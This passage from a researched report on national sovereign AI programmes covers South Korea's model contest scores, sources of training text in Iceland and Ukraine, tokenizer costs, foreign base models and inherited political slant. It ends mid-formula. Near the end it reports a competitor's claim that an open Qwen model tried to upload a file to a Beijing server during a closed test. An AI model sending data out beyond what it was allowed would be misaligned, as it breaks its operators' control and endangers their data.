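The four remaining teams released new models in July 2026, and the ministry scored each out of 100. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, a report from the Korean news site iNews24, sets out how the points were divided:

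- **Benchmarks, 40 points.** An index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, counted for 25. A benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, a Korean state body, counted for 15.
- **Experts, 35 points.** Ten outside specialists, five of them academics, gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the effects they expected on the wider economy.
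- **Users, 25 points.** The heads of 49 AI startups tried the models and awarded up to 15 points. Ordinary citizens awarded up to 10.

The ministry included citizens because a high test score doesn't show whether people find a model helpful at home or at work. It chose 200 people at random within quotas for sex and age that matched the population register, and 185 took part. It had also raised the points for wider effects from 10 to 15 after the first stage, when critics asked for more weight on practical use.

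On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif was out, without giving individual totals. It released the full results nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported these scores:

| Team and model | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
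| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif scored 2.4 points higher than SK Telecom on the benchmarks, but 2.2 lower with the experts and 5.0 lower with the users, so it finished 4.8 points behind overall. It finished 3.2 points behind LG, the team it had to beat to avoid elimination.

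Motif's lead on benchmarks was larger than the contest points suggest. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. According to the ministry, this was the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. The published contest points are consistent with each index point being worth a quarter of a contest point. Since no model comes near 100 on the index, this conversion reduced Motif's 12-point index lead over SK Telecom to about 3 contest points.

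The ministry could also reasonably have converted the user scores by giving the best model all 25 points and the others a proportional share. Motif would then have finished third with about 79 points, and LG would have been eliminated with just under 78. The user scores separated the teams most, although they were nominally worth 25 points and the benchmarks 40. The gap between the best and worst teams was 5.0 points on user scores, 4.0 on benchmarks and 2.4 on expert scores.

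Motif would have finished last even if the citizens' scores had not counted. Its worst result came from the startup heads, who work with AI professionally. The ministry did not publish how Motif's 14.1 user points divided between the two panels, but the range can be worked out from the averages and top scores. Motif must have received between 5.4 and 6.5 of the citizens' 10 points, against 7.6 for LG, and between 7.6 and 8.7 of the startup heads' 15, against 11.3 for LG.

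Both panels knew which company had made each model. Motif and some other participants objected that users might have rewarded famous names, and Kan and colleagues suspect the same. Nobody has measured the effect. Upstage, also a startup, scored only 0.8 below LG with users, so a preference for big companies can't fully explain the user scores. One industry executive pointed out that users may also have been judging the chat interface and its added tools as much as the model.

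Vice minister Ryu Je-myung defended the result by praising Motif's technology but saying it had done somewhat worse in "usability and applicability" (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). SK Telecom already ran its models in large commercial services. Upstage had tied its model to the web portal Daum and was working with a Korean chip maker. Motif, with fewer than 30 employees, could hardly match that within a few months. Kan and colleagues thought the government should have helped Motif put its model to practical use instead of dropping it for falling short there.

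The ministry and its critics also disagreed over whether benchmark scores could be trusted. An American data company had offered the contestants material that it said would raise their scores on particular tests, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis had found no sign that the models had memorised the tests. Critics answered that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's output and can't tell how its makers trained it. Some of the surviving companies then asked for benchmarks to count for less. They stood to gain from this change, since they had all scored below Motif.

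### How much of the score measures Korean language and culture

Very little of the score measures Korean language skills or knowledge of Korea. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests of subjects such as coding, science, office work and the use of banking tools, and none is about Korea. Korean is one of seven fields in the state benchmark. If the seven count equally, the Korean language was worth about two points out of 100. Knowledge of the country's history and customs had no separate points, and neither did values, though the state benchmark has a safety field that may touch on values.

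Even those few points hardly affected the ranking. SK Telecom came first on the state benchmark with 13.4, and the published figures imply that no team scored below 12.7. A model could easily lose more than that 0.7-point gap in the startup heads' marks alone. The user panels were asked to judge whether answers were accurate and useful. Culture might have affected their marks, because Koreans will notice a chatbot's awkward manners or mistakes about Korean life, but the marks don't separate a culturally tone-deaf reply from a slow one.

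Several Korean academics think the balance is wrong. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said that a sovereign model has to suit the country's factories, language, culture and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indexes only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the total score, and warned that a greater weight would steer the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. The Artificial Analysis index already counted for 25 percent, so Lee's proposal would have changed little unless the ministry also included criteria specific to Korea in the other 75 points.

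The ministry's priorities make sense if the main goal is independence. A Korean company that can train a strong model from scratch serves that goal whether or not the model can name the Joseon dynasty's holidays. The contest is much less suited to producing a model that reflects Korean culture, because a team could win without putting particular effort into that.

### Where the contest stands

In August 2026 Bae said the evaluation system was lagging behind global standards, and in September reporters learned that the ministry was considering whether to hold the final evaluation. At the start of October the ministry decided to keep the contest and add a second, much larger project to build a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open models.

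Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for the new project, ten times the contest's budget. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of NVIDIA's newest processors and 800 billion would buy training data. The state would invest the money as equity rather than give it away, possibly through a company set up for the purpose, and private firms would have to match it. None of the money had been spent when the ministry announced the project. The call for applications had to wait until the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, and the ministry expected to choose where to invest around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

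SK Telecom, Upstage and LG remain in the contest and have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models. The ministry plans to finish the third evaluation in mid-February. The two winners will each get 1,000 processors throughout 2027 and can either join the larger project or adapt their models for particular industries. The scoring rules were not settled in early November. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported that the ministry and the teams were discussing a user test that hides the names of companies and models. The government had earlier objected that users could identify a model by asking it questions.

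The larger project may leave the contest without much purpose. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the stronger model if it succeeds, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry says the two will serve different needs. But the contest originally aimed to build a model close to the world's best, and the ministry gave it a more modest role only after the best models had pulled further ahead.

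### Contest, grant or contract

A government can also give a grant to a group of universities or hire a company. Each method favours a different kind of builder.

Grants suit researchers, who tend to put their own questions ahead of a finished product, as Eurotra and Estonia's open grant competition showed. Universities have less reason than companies to keep their methods secret, and Apertus is the clearest example of their openness. A large consortium can include countries that could not build a model alone, as Latam-GPT does, but the members of a consortium have to agree on a great deal before they can build anything, as Eurotra's did.

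A contract suits a company that already has infrastructure and customers. Among the recent national models, Malaysia's ILMU comes closest to this arrangement, although Fulcrum describes no state contract behind it. YTL, a conglomerate that owns data centres, built ILMU from scratch with the University of Malaya and launched it with partners in e-commerce, media and telecommunications. Such a company can put a model to use quickly, but the government has no rival model to compare it with, so it depends heavily on the terms it sets at the start. A state that hires a national champion without terms like those the Dutch-speaking governments sought from Systran may later struggle to establish what it paid for.

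A contest lets the government compare teams, and it can do so cheaply. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing to develop its model, including experiments. Four teams also produced four open-weight models, which anyone can use even if the ministry drops the team that made them. But the teams have to do well on whatever the judges measure every six months, which leaves little room for slower work such as collecting text or building tests of Korean culture. The contest also splits the chips among teams doing much the same thing. Ryu said the contestants had told the ministry that competing with the world's best would take an approach like the new project's, which pools resources.

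Losing also harms a company in a way that a rejected grant application does not. Ryu admitted that the contest had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". Kan and colleagues fear that Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University argued that what happens to the eliminated teams over the following six months will show whether the ministry really wants to build up an industry.

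## Where the training text comes from

No matter how a government chooses its builders, they need text in the national language, and speakers of a small language have written a limited amount of it. The builders notice the shortage first in pre-training.

### How much text each stage needs

Pre-training takes continuous text of almost any kind, and a strong model needs trillions of tokens. Continued pre-training takes the same kind of text but needs less, such as the 200 billion tokens used for SEA-LION. Post-training needs thousands or millions of requests paired with good answers. A test may need only one or two thousand questions. Any pre-training collection will also supply the sample text builders need to make a tokenizer.

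People can write material for post-training and testing to order, as Miðeind's 40 volunteers did for GPT-4, but pre-training requires too much text to produce this way. A writer who produced 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 11,000 years to match the 2.7 billion words of the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus.

That corpus grows slowly even with state funding. It grew from 1.25 billion words in its 2018 edition to 1.87 billion in its 2021 edition, according to *Help Yourself from the Buffet* by Nikulásdóttir, Arnardóttir and colleagues. The table compares it with the web text that Hernández-Cano and colleagues prepared for the first stage of training Apertus. The comparison uses a rough guess of two tokens per Icelandic word.

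| Collection | Billions of tokens | Share if mixed with the English web text |
|---|---|---|
| English web text for Apertus | 4,815 | – |
| Web text in all other languages for Apertus | 3,557 | 42% |
| Southeast Asian text for SEA-LION, several languages | About 200 | 4% |
| Icelandic text supplied to OpenAI | About 8 | 0.17% |
| Icelandic Gigaword Corpus | About 5.4 | 0.11% |

If builders simply added the Icelandic corpus to the English text, about one token in 900 would be Icelandic. The Swiss team added 1.78 billion tokens of old books to its training text only to test how much the model memorised. Those books are a third of the size of Iceland's national corpus.

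The 3,557 billion tokens in other languages cover some 1,800 languages, an average of about 2 billion each. The Swiss team kept the languages in the proportions found on the web, where a few have most of the text. It filtered the 20 largest languages for quality and kept the best third. To preserve the proportions, it then took a random third of the text in every smaller language, so the early stages of training left out two-thirds of the text in the languages that had the least.

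Builders can also repeat the national text. But to make Icelandic a tenth of a 15-trillion-token training run, the length of Apertus's, they would have to repeat the whole corpus about 280 times, and a model learns less from each further repetition. Apertus's Swiss developers tested for memorisation only up to 128 repetitions.

### Text from the open web

A web crawl collects what people publish online, including news, shop pages, forums and advertising. It captures everyday culture better than a library does, but only for people who write online in their own language. Iceland's planners feared that Icelanders would increasingly use computers in English, which would leave less Icelandic for a crawl to collect.

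Crawled text is also worse in smaller languages. The Swiss team had toxicity filters for only nine languages, applied quality filters to only the 20 largest, and left the rest unfiltered. To protect privacy, it replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but left people's names in place.

European Union copyright law lets developers copy text they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners of online text must do this in a machine-readable form, usually robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers to keep out. Most developers who respect the file check it only when they crawl, so an objection added in 2024 does not affect a copy made in 2015.

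The Swiss team also applied website owners' later objections to text that had already been crawled. It took the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that had contributed the most text, and checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 for rules against AI crawlers. If a site had such a rule, the team deleted all of its text from the 2013 to 2024 crawls. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the others.

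The loss is small enough that other national programmes could accept it, but the method protects owners only partly. The team treated a missing file as permission and never checked sites outside the two lists. Small languages probably have many such sites, because the ranking favours sites with a lot of text. The file also records the website owner's choice rather than the author's, so a novelist has no protection if someone posts their chapters on a permissive site.

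### Text from libraries, broadcasters and the state

Libraries and archives hold edited prose that a web crawl mostly misses, such as novels, scholarship and old newspapers. But a library that owns a book rarely owns the copyright, so a programme has to negotiate with publishers and authors. Iceland's corpus has two licences for this reason. About half the text is under a standard open licence, and the other half is under a custom one for publishers who could not accept those terms. Both allow anyone to train language models on the text.

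Some concessions make the text less useful. Iceland's corpus holds its books only as short shuffled fragments, so a model can't learn from them how an argument or a story develops over a chapter. Broadcasters have recordings of how people talk, which books and websites don't supply, but the recordings have to be transcribed first. Automatic transcription needs a good speech recogniser, which small languages often lack.

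Parliamentary and court texts are legally the easiest to use, since many countries put official texts outside copyright. But a model trained heavily on them will learn a great deal about procedure and may answer everyday questions in bureaucratic language. Court rulings can also name private people. Since 2021 the Icelandic corpus has kept speeches, laws and rulings in separate parts, so developers can choose how much of each to use.

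Official text can also be foreign text in translation. Iceland has a large collection of Icelandic text paired with English, mainly used to train translation systems. Its largest part is European Economic Area regulations, whose content comes from Brussels.

### Text written to order or translated by machine

Commissioned writing is the only source that lets a programme choose exactly what culture to include, and the contract can settle the rights. The Swiss team had example answers prepared in Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's national languages, and its post-training data cover 149 languages in all. However, commissioning produces relatively little text, and a few dozen writers have to represent a whole population.

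Machine translation can turn any amount of English text into any language the system handles. Iceland's programme published a large collection of text that its own systems had translated from Wikipedia, legal documents and news. Translated text helps a model learn vocabulary and grammar if the translation is good. But an American example about tipping waiters or filing a tax return still describes American practice when translated into Icelandic. The original text's licence also applies to the translation.

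Kayser-Bril reports that enthusiasts for Greenland spent years filling the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools. He adds, half seriously, that they may have improved the island's security by making its language harder for foreign software to process.

Such damage can spread beyond Wikipedia. Builders regard Wikipedia as clean text, and the Swiss team added it in the last stage of pre-training, which it reserved for its best material. The filter for FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied most of Apertus's non-English text, also uses lists of each language's most common words drawn from Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia is mostly gibberish, its list may be wrong, and the filter could discard good pages and keep bad ones.

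### The Taiwanese model that answered as if from Beijing

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, took a chatbot offline a few days after people began testing it. When asked the date of National Day, the chatbot gave 1 October, the national day of the People's Republic of China, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. It also described itself as Chinese and named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader (Taipei Times, 2023). *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the academy's language laboratory built the model on Meta's Llama 2 for research on the Ming and Qing dynasties.

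The academy said in a statement that a small team with little money had done the work and that inadequate, biased training data had caused the answers. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) explains that a researcher had taken example questions and answers written in simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and converted them into the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Conversion changes the script but not the content, so an answer that gives 1 October as National Day still does after conversion.

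Only one of the two data sets involved, the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist collection, is from mainland China, although Global Voices describes both as mainland Chinese. The other, dolly-15K, came from employees of the American company Databricks. The mainland set is the more likely source of the trouble.

Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at the academy, gave a different explanation a month later. He blamed Chinese web pages in the training data of Llama 2, the chatbot's base model. Both explanations could be true. Most of Llama 2's training text was English, but whatever Chinese it included would have come largely from the mainland, which has about sixty times as many people as Taiwan. The converted examples would then have strengthened a tendency the model already had. Separating the two causes would require training the same base model on Taiwanese examples alone and asking it the same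 questions.

On either account, nobody had to intend the result. The team needed examples in Chinese, and the mainland was the largest source of free ones. A small country that shares a language with a big neighbour can expect the same problem if it collects text without checking who wrote it. If the model is fluent in the national language, the problem will go unnoticed until somebody asks it about politics.

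The team behind Taiwan's state-run model, TAIDE, spent 12 months collecting text before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and then needed only four days of training and basic testing to produce a new version, according to the Taipei Times' *NSTC releases new AI language model*. Training was quick because that version had only 8 billion weights, but the team could also reuse the text each time a better foreign model came out.

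### Ukraine's national corpus

Ukraine is trying to build a national corpus at the same time as the model that will be trained on it. In June 2025 its Ministry of Digital Transformation and Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator, agreed to create a national language model, and they later chose Google's open-weight Gemma as its base. Kyivstar builds and pays for the model while the ministry prepares the data, according to Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ*. The partners missed launch deadlines of December 2025 and late spring 2026 for the model, now named Syaivo ("radiance"). In August the ministry promised a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

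Copyright was one reason for the delay. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then the acting minister, said a ministry can't automatically gather protected text as private companies do, and that some partners had given a "hard no" to the use of their data. "If we receive even one lawsuit, the entire project will fall apart," he said in an interview quoted in dev.ua's *The start of the national LLM is being slowed down by data collection*. He had reason to be cautious because the government wants to run public services on the model. If he is right about the law, the ministry is adapting a model whose maker could collect Ukrainian text more freely than Ukraine's government could.

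Copyright explains only part of the delay. Bornyakov also blamed slow hiring and the time it took to choose a base model. The team later decided to train a trial model with 4 billion weights before the larger one.

Bornyakov wanted a new rule under which developers could train on anything posted publicly on a website. He did not mention a right for owners to opt out, and without one the rule would be looser than the Swiss practice. In the meantime, the ministry invited companies, schools and cultural bodies in January 2026 to donate Ukrainian texts. dev.ua reported that the ministry offered them legal protection and a credit in the project's final report, but did not mention payment.

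By August, about 90 state bodies, research institutes, media outlets and universities were supplying material, and the state archives alone had handed over more than 10 terabytes, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). That much plain text would hold hundreds of billions of words, so most of the material must be page images, which hold far less text per terabyte. If each page takes up a megabyte and holds 300 words, the archives have supplied about 3 billion words, roughly the size of the Icelandic corpus. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

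Software has to turn the images into text, and it makes mistakes. In November the project recruited volunteers to check the software's output against the scans, InternetUA reported. They correct misread words, add missing lines, separate wrongly joined fragments and mark handwritten passages. This slow work comes before anyone has judged whether a document belongs in the corpus. Ukrainian archives hold a great many records from Russian imperial and Soviet rule, so the builders also have to decide how much of that material to use to train a model meant to represent an independent Ukraine.

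On 11 November 2026 the government gave the corpus a legal basis. Its decree, described in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект заговорить українською* (2026), gives the ministry three months after it takes effect to create the corpus. Government bodies must hand over data within a month of a request, after removing anything that identifies individuals. The decree only recommends that archives, libraries, schools and businesses contribute, and all transfers must respect copyright. It therefore settles how the state handles its own text but does not solve Bornyakov's main problem, text that belongs to others.

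The three months from mid-November end in mid-February, so the official corpus may not be ready until after the public has begun testing the model. The team already has text to train on, and the corpus will mainly help later versions and other developers.

Any company or sole trader that develops or tests language models may apply for access, as long as it uses the data only for that purpose. The decree bars anyone who does business in Russia or Belarus, and anyone under sanctions. In August the ministry still planned to publish the project's Ukrainian data sets openly, which would let Russian developers download them too. The ministry can both restrict access and publish openly only if it leaves part of the corpus unpublished.

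### Why governments pay for computers first

Few governments pay for text as directly as Ukraine and Iceland do. CNAS found that data projects made up 5 percent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, which comes to just two projects. Only one in five governments in its index backs a project with an explicit data component.

These figures somewhat understate the work on data. Ukraine's corpus was built as part of a model project, and a project as small as Slovakia's might not meet the index's requirement of material public investment. But the low cost of corpora can't explain the whole gap, because the index counts small and large projects equally.

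Data centres are easier to fund than text corpora because investors can rent out the processors, while a free corpus earns nothing. *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the ministry, which had asked institutions to donate text, announced plans for a large AI data centre with private investors. A ministry can also order processors from one supplier in one contract, whereas a corpus requires agreements with dozens of owners, any of whom may refuse or sue. Hospitals and universities can use the processors even if the language model fails.

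Some governments may also hesitate to publish data that would help competitors. Lu and colleagues warn that publishing pre-training data undermines the unique advantage of a country's models, since foreign companies can train on it too. Iceland, by contrast, wanted foreign companies to train on its data. A government that hopes to sell its model, or to keep it ahead of foreign ones in the national language, has a reason to spend its money on something it can keep to itself.

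Whether countries are wrong to favour computers over text depends on what they are building. A programme that trains from scratch, as the Swiss did, can take most of its text from the public web and needs millions of processor hours, so computing is the main constraint. South Korea's planned project is of this type, with nearly five times as much budgeted for processors as for data. A country that adapts a foreign model to a small language is in the position of the TAIDE team, which needed a year for the text and four days for the training, so more processors would have saved it very little time.

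## Building on a foreign base model or from scratch

Once a programme has its text, it can train a model from random weights, or download weights that a foreign company has already trained and continue training them. This choice largely determines the cost, and it also determines whose tokenizer, licence and earlier training the national model carries.

### The steps, costs and skills of each route

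A team building a model from scratch first fixes the number of weights, how they connect, the vocabulary size and the longest text the model can take in. Changing any of these later usually means starting again. The team then mixes text from the web, books and program code in chosen proportions and trains the model on thousands of processors for weeks before post-training and testing.

A team that adapts a foreign model first compares the available models on its own language and reads their licences. It then continues pre-training on national text, usually mixed with English so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. The Emirati team that adapted its own Falcon-H1 model to Arabic used 160.9 billion Arabic tokens and 155.9 billion English ones. Post-training and testing follow, as they do for a model built from scratch.

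Lu and colleagues collected published training figures for many models. The table gives training costs for four of them at two dollars per GPU hour, the rate implied by the published costs of DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1.

| Model | Starting weights | Size in weights | Tokens in pre-training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Random | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 6 million | $12 million |
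| DeepSeek V3, China | Random | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work at a time | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3.1, United States | Random | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Llama 3 | 70 billion | 200 billion | 76,000 | $150,000 |

These sums cover processor time only and leave out failed experiments, salaries and text.

Adapting a smaller model costs even less. AI Singapore also adapted a Gemma model with 9 billion weights on a single group of eight processors. Lu and colleagues list 1,350 GPU hours for it, but this is probably the length of the run rather than the total for all eight processors, because scaling down from the larger SEA-LION gives nearly 10,000 GPU hours, close to eight times 1,350. On either reading, the processor time cost less than $25,000.

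The routes also need different people. A team building from scratch needs engineers who have done it before, because theory settles few design questions and companies keep many of the best training methods secret. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead designer can delay an ambitious project by months or years. The team must also keep thousands of processors running together. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. A team adapting a finished model mainly needs people who can clean text, write good example answers and run a training job on a few dozen or a few hundred processors.

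However, fewer than 30 people at South Korea's Motif trained its high-scoring model from scratch on about $15 million of computing. A middle-sized state could afford that much computing, though few such states have a team that could use it as well.

The cost also recurs, because commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year, and a national model that is not updated will lose users to them. A programme that trains from scratch has to pay for another full training run, while one that adapts foreign models can reuse its training text on the next base model, as the TAIDE programme did.

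### Where the foreign models come from

In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez analysed the 50 model projects in the CNAS index as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed how they were built, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a foreign or other existing base named 36 base models between them, since some used several. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives these counts:

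| Base model | Maker | Uses out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper, a speech recogniser | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and the Latin American project Latam-GPT all build on Llama, an American model. Some governments close to the United States chose Chinese models. K2 Think, which a state university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It came out a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a flagship American-Emirati data centre project.

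By mid-2026 three-fifths of the foreign bases were still American, according to CNAS, and Llama was still the most used. Qwen appeared in projects in Singapore, Thailand, Uganda, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, the only country added since January. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base that 01.AI has not published. That is a weaker position than starting from open weights, because outsiders can't compare AlemLLM with the model it came from.

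Models trained from scratch made up about 40 percent of all model projects by mid-2026, which CNAS calls a new high. That is a rise since January if one counts only the 17 of 50 projects (34 percent) that had trained solely from scratch, but not if one adds the four that used both approaches, which brings the January share to 42 percent. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, which CNAS attributes to governments' fear of losing access to foreign suppliers.

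About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS says all of them lag far behind the strongest models. Its data end in June 2026, a month before Motif released the model that scored well on the index.

### What a foreign tokenizer costs

Developers who adapt a foreign model inherit a vocabulary chosen with other languages in mind. Researchers measure the effect using fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. A fertility of 1 means that every word is a single token.

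Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, rises fastest in languages with their own scripts. Tokenizers build tokens from bytes, and an English letter takes one byte, a Ukrainian letter two and a Khmer letter three. If a tokenizer has learned no useful merges for Khmer, an eight-letter word can become as many as 24 tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the same content can take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

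*The Token Tax* gives an example of a text that takes 1,000,000 tokens in English and 2,000,000 in a "Language X". Suppose a ministry wants to feed both versions to Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's newest large model. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, and the model can take in a million tokens at once.

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the document | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
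| Price of reading it | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Part that fits in one request | All | Half |
| Price of an answer that takes 10,000 tokens in English | $0.045 | $0.09 |

A government that runs a model on its own machines doesn't pay per token, but the model still writes one token at a time. An answer in a language that needs twice as many tokens per word as English therefore takes about twice as long and twice the processor time. Limits on how many tokens a model can handle at once affect small models most. The Singaporean model with 9 billion weights takes 8,192 tokens, which is about 6,000 words of ordinary English but only 3,000 words of such a language.

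*The Token Tax* (2025) also estimates that training costs four times as much for Language X, on the assumption that computation grows with the square of the text's length. That estimate is too high because the square applies only within a single passage. Developers split training text into passages of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens make twice as many passages and cost about twice as much.

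For real languages the ratio is often higher than two. The builders of Chariot-1 reported that OpenAI's tokenizer needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens as theirs for Indian text. At that ratio, a document that takes 1,000,000 tokens with their tokenizer would cost $3.75 to read instead of $1.50 at Alibaba's price.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) compared six tokenizers on the same texts in each language and highlighted a penalty for Ukrainian. Ukraine is building its own model on the Gemma family, whose third generation has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. This is twice the size of Llama 3's and leaves more room for whole Ukrainian words.

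Builders can also repair a tokenizer they inherit. Researchers found in 2021 that giving more of the vocabulary to poorly served languages cut the average number of tokens per word in those languages by 15 to 30 percent. But each new entry has its own weights, which must be trained before the model can use it. A team that trains from scratch avoids this problem because it can design the vocabulary before training starts.

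### Knowledge and licence terms

A derived model also inherits what its base model learned, and its builders can rarely check the text the base model was trained on. If Llama had learned something wrong about Malay history, the SEA-LION team could only have found the error by prompting the model.

The inherited licence can also impose conditions. Llama 3's terms require the name of any published model made from it to start with "Llama", so Singapore's model is officially called Llama-SEA-LION. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 26 of the 50 national projects released weights on permissive terms and 11 attached restrictions, such as required credit or a ban on commercial use. A government that wants domestic companies to sell products built on its model therefore needs to check the terms before it picks a base.

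### Whether political slant comes with the weights

A model meant to reflect one country's norms should not reflect another's. Researchers have mostly looked for the source of political slant by comparing a base model with the chat version its developer post-trained from it.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) studied seven such pairs of open-weight models, from seven laboratories in the United States, France and China. Each model had to pick an answer to multiple-choice questions on geopolitics, asked in English, French and Chinese. The study found that the slant entered in post-training, and that the language of the question could amplify it. If the slant came from the pre-training text, the base models should already have shown it.

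*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a similar pattern on the left-right scale. Base models scored around zero on total bias, and training them to follow instructions moved them clearly to the left. No model ended up clearly on the right, and size made little difference among the open models.

Both findings share a weakness. Base models continue text and answer questionnaires badly, so the estimates for them in *Only a Little to the Left* are very uncertain. A model that picks answers almost at random will also average near zero, whatever it absorbed in pre-training. An older study by Feng and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that the political slant of the pre-training text predicted how a model later behaved on contested topics. The two results can both be true if pre-training gives a model many ways to answer and post-training makes one of them the default.

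If post-training matters most, the Taiwanese chatbot that gave 1 October as National Day probably got its answers more from the converted mainland examples than from Llama 2's pre-training text. In that case, the team could have avoided the problem by checking its example answers.

The evidence on refusals is clearer. *R1dacted* (2025) presents 10,030 prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics, built to trigger refusals in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), that research found that the refusals persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from R1, meaning models trained to imitate its answers. A programme that trains from scratch can therefore still import refusals if it uses a foreign chatbot to write its example answers.

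Chinese origin alone does not predict refusals. When the same researchers gave all 10,030 prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, it clearly refused only 13, most of them about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. But counting refusals misses evasive answers and answers that repeat an official line, which the literature calls soft censorship. The low count therefore doesn't show that a national model built on Qwen will treat Taiwan or Tibet neutrally.

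*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible sources of DeepSeek's suppression of information: the training text, deliberate fine-tuning and a filter that checks answers afterwards. A filter on DeepSeek's own website is not included in the downloaded weights, but anything learned in training is, and it may pass into other products without their users knowing.

These comparisons show where political slant arises in one company's model, but not how it changes when another country's programme adapts that model. A direct test would train one foreign base model further on a national corpus, post-train it on local examples, and ask it the same political questions after each stage. A programme that adapts a foreign model already has all the versions it needs, and could run the test for very little money.

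A derived model could also inherit its base model's behaviour, which matters as governments start using models that operate software. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, Qwen's developer, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

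### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea tried to keep models built on foreign ones out of its national model contest, and the contest led to the most detailed public argument so far about what counts as building from scratch. The call for applications required a model developed in Korea from design through pre-training, with no licensing problems involving anyone else's model. This ruled out further training of a foreign model but left open whether a team could reuse part of one.

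The five teams presented their models on 30 December 2025. Within days, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, made the first accusation, suggesting that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models and found that some of their weights had a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists a and b it is

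(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

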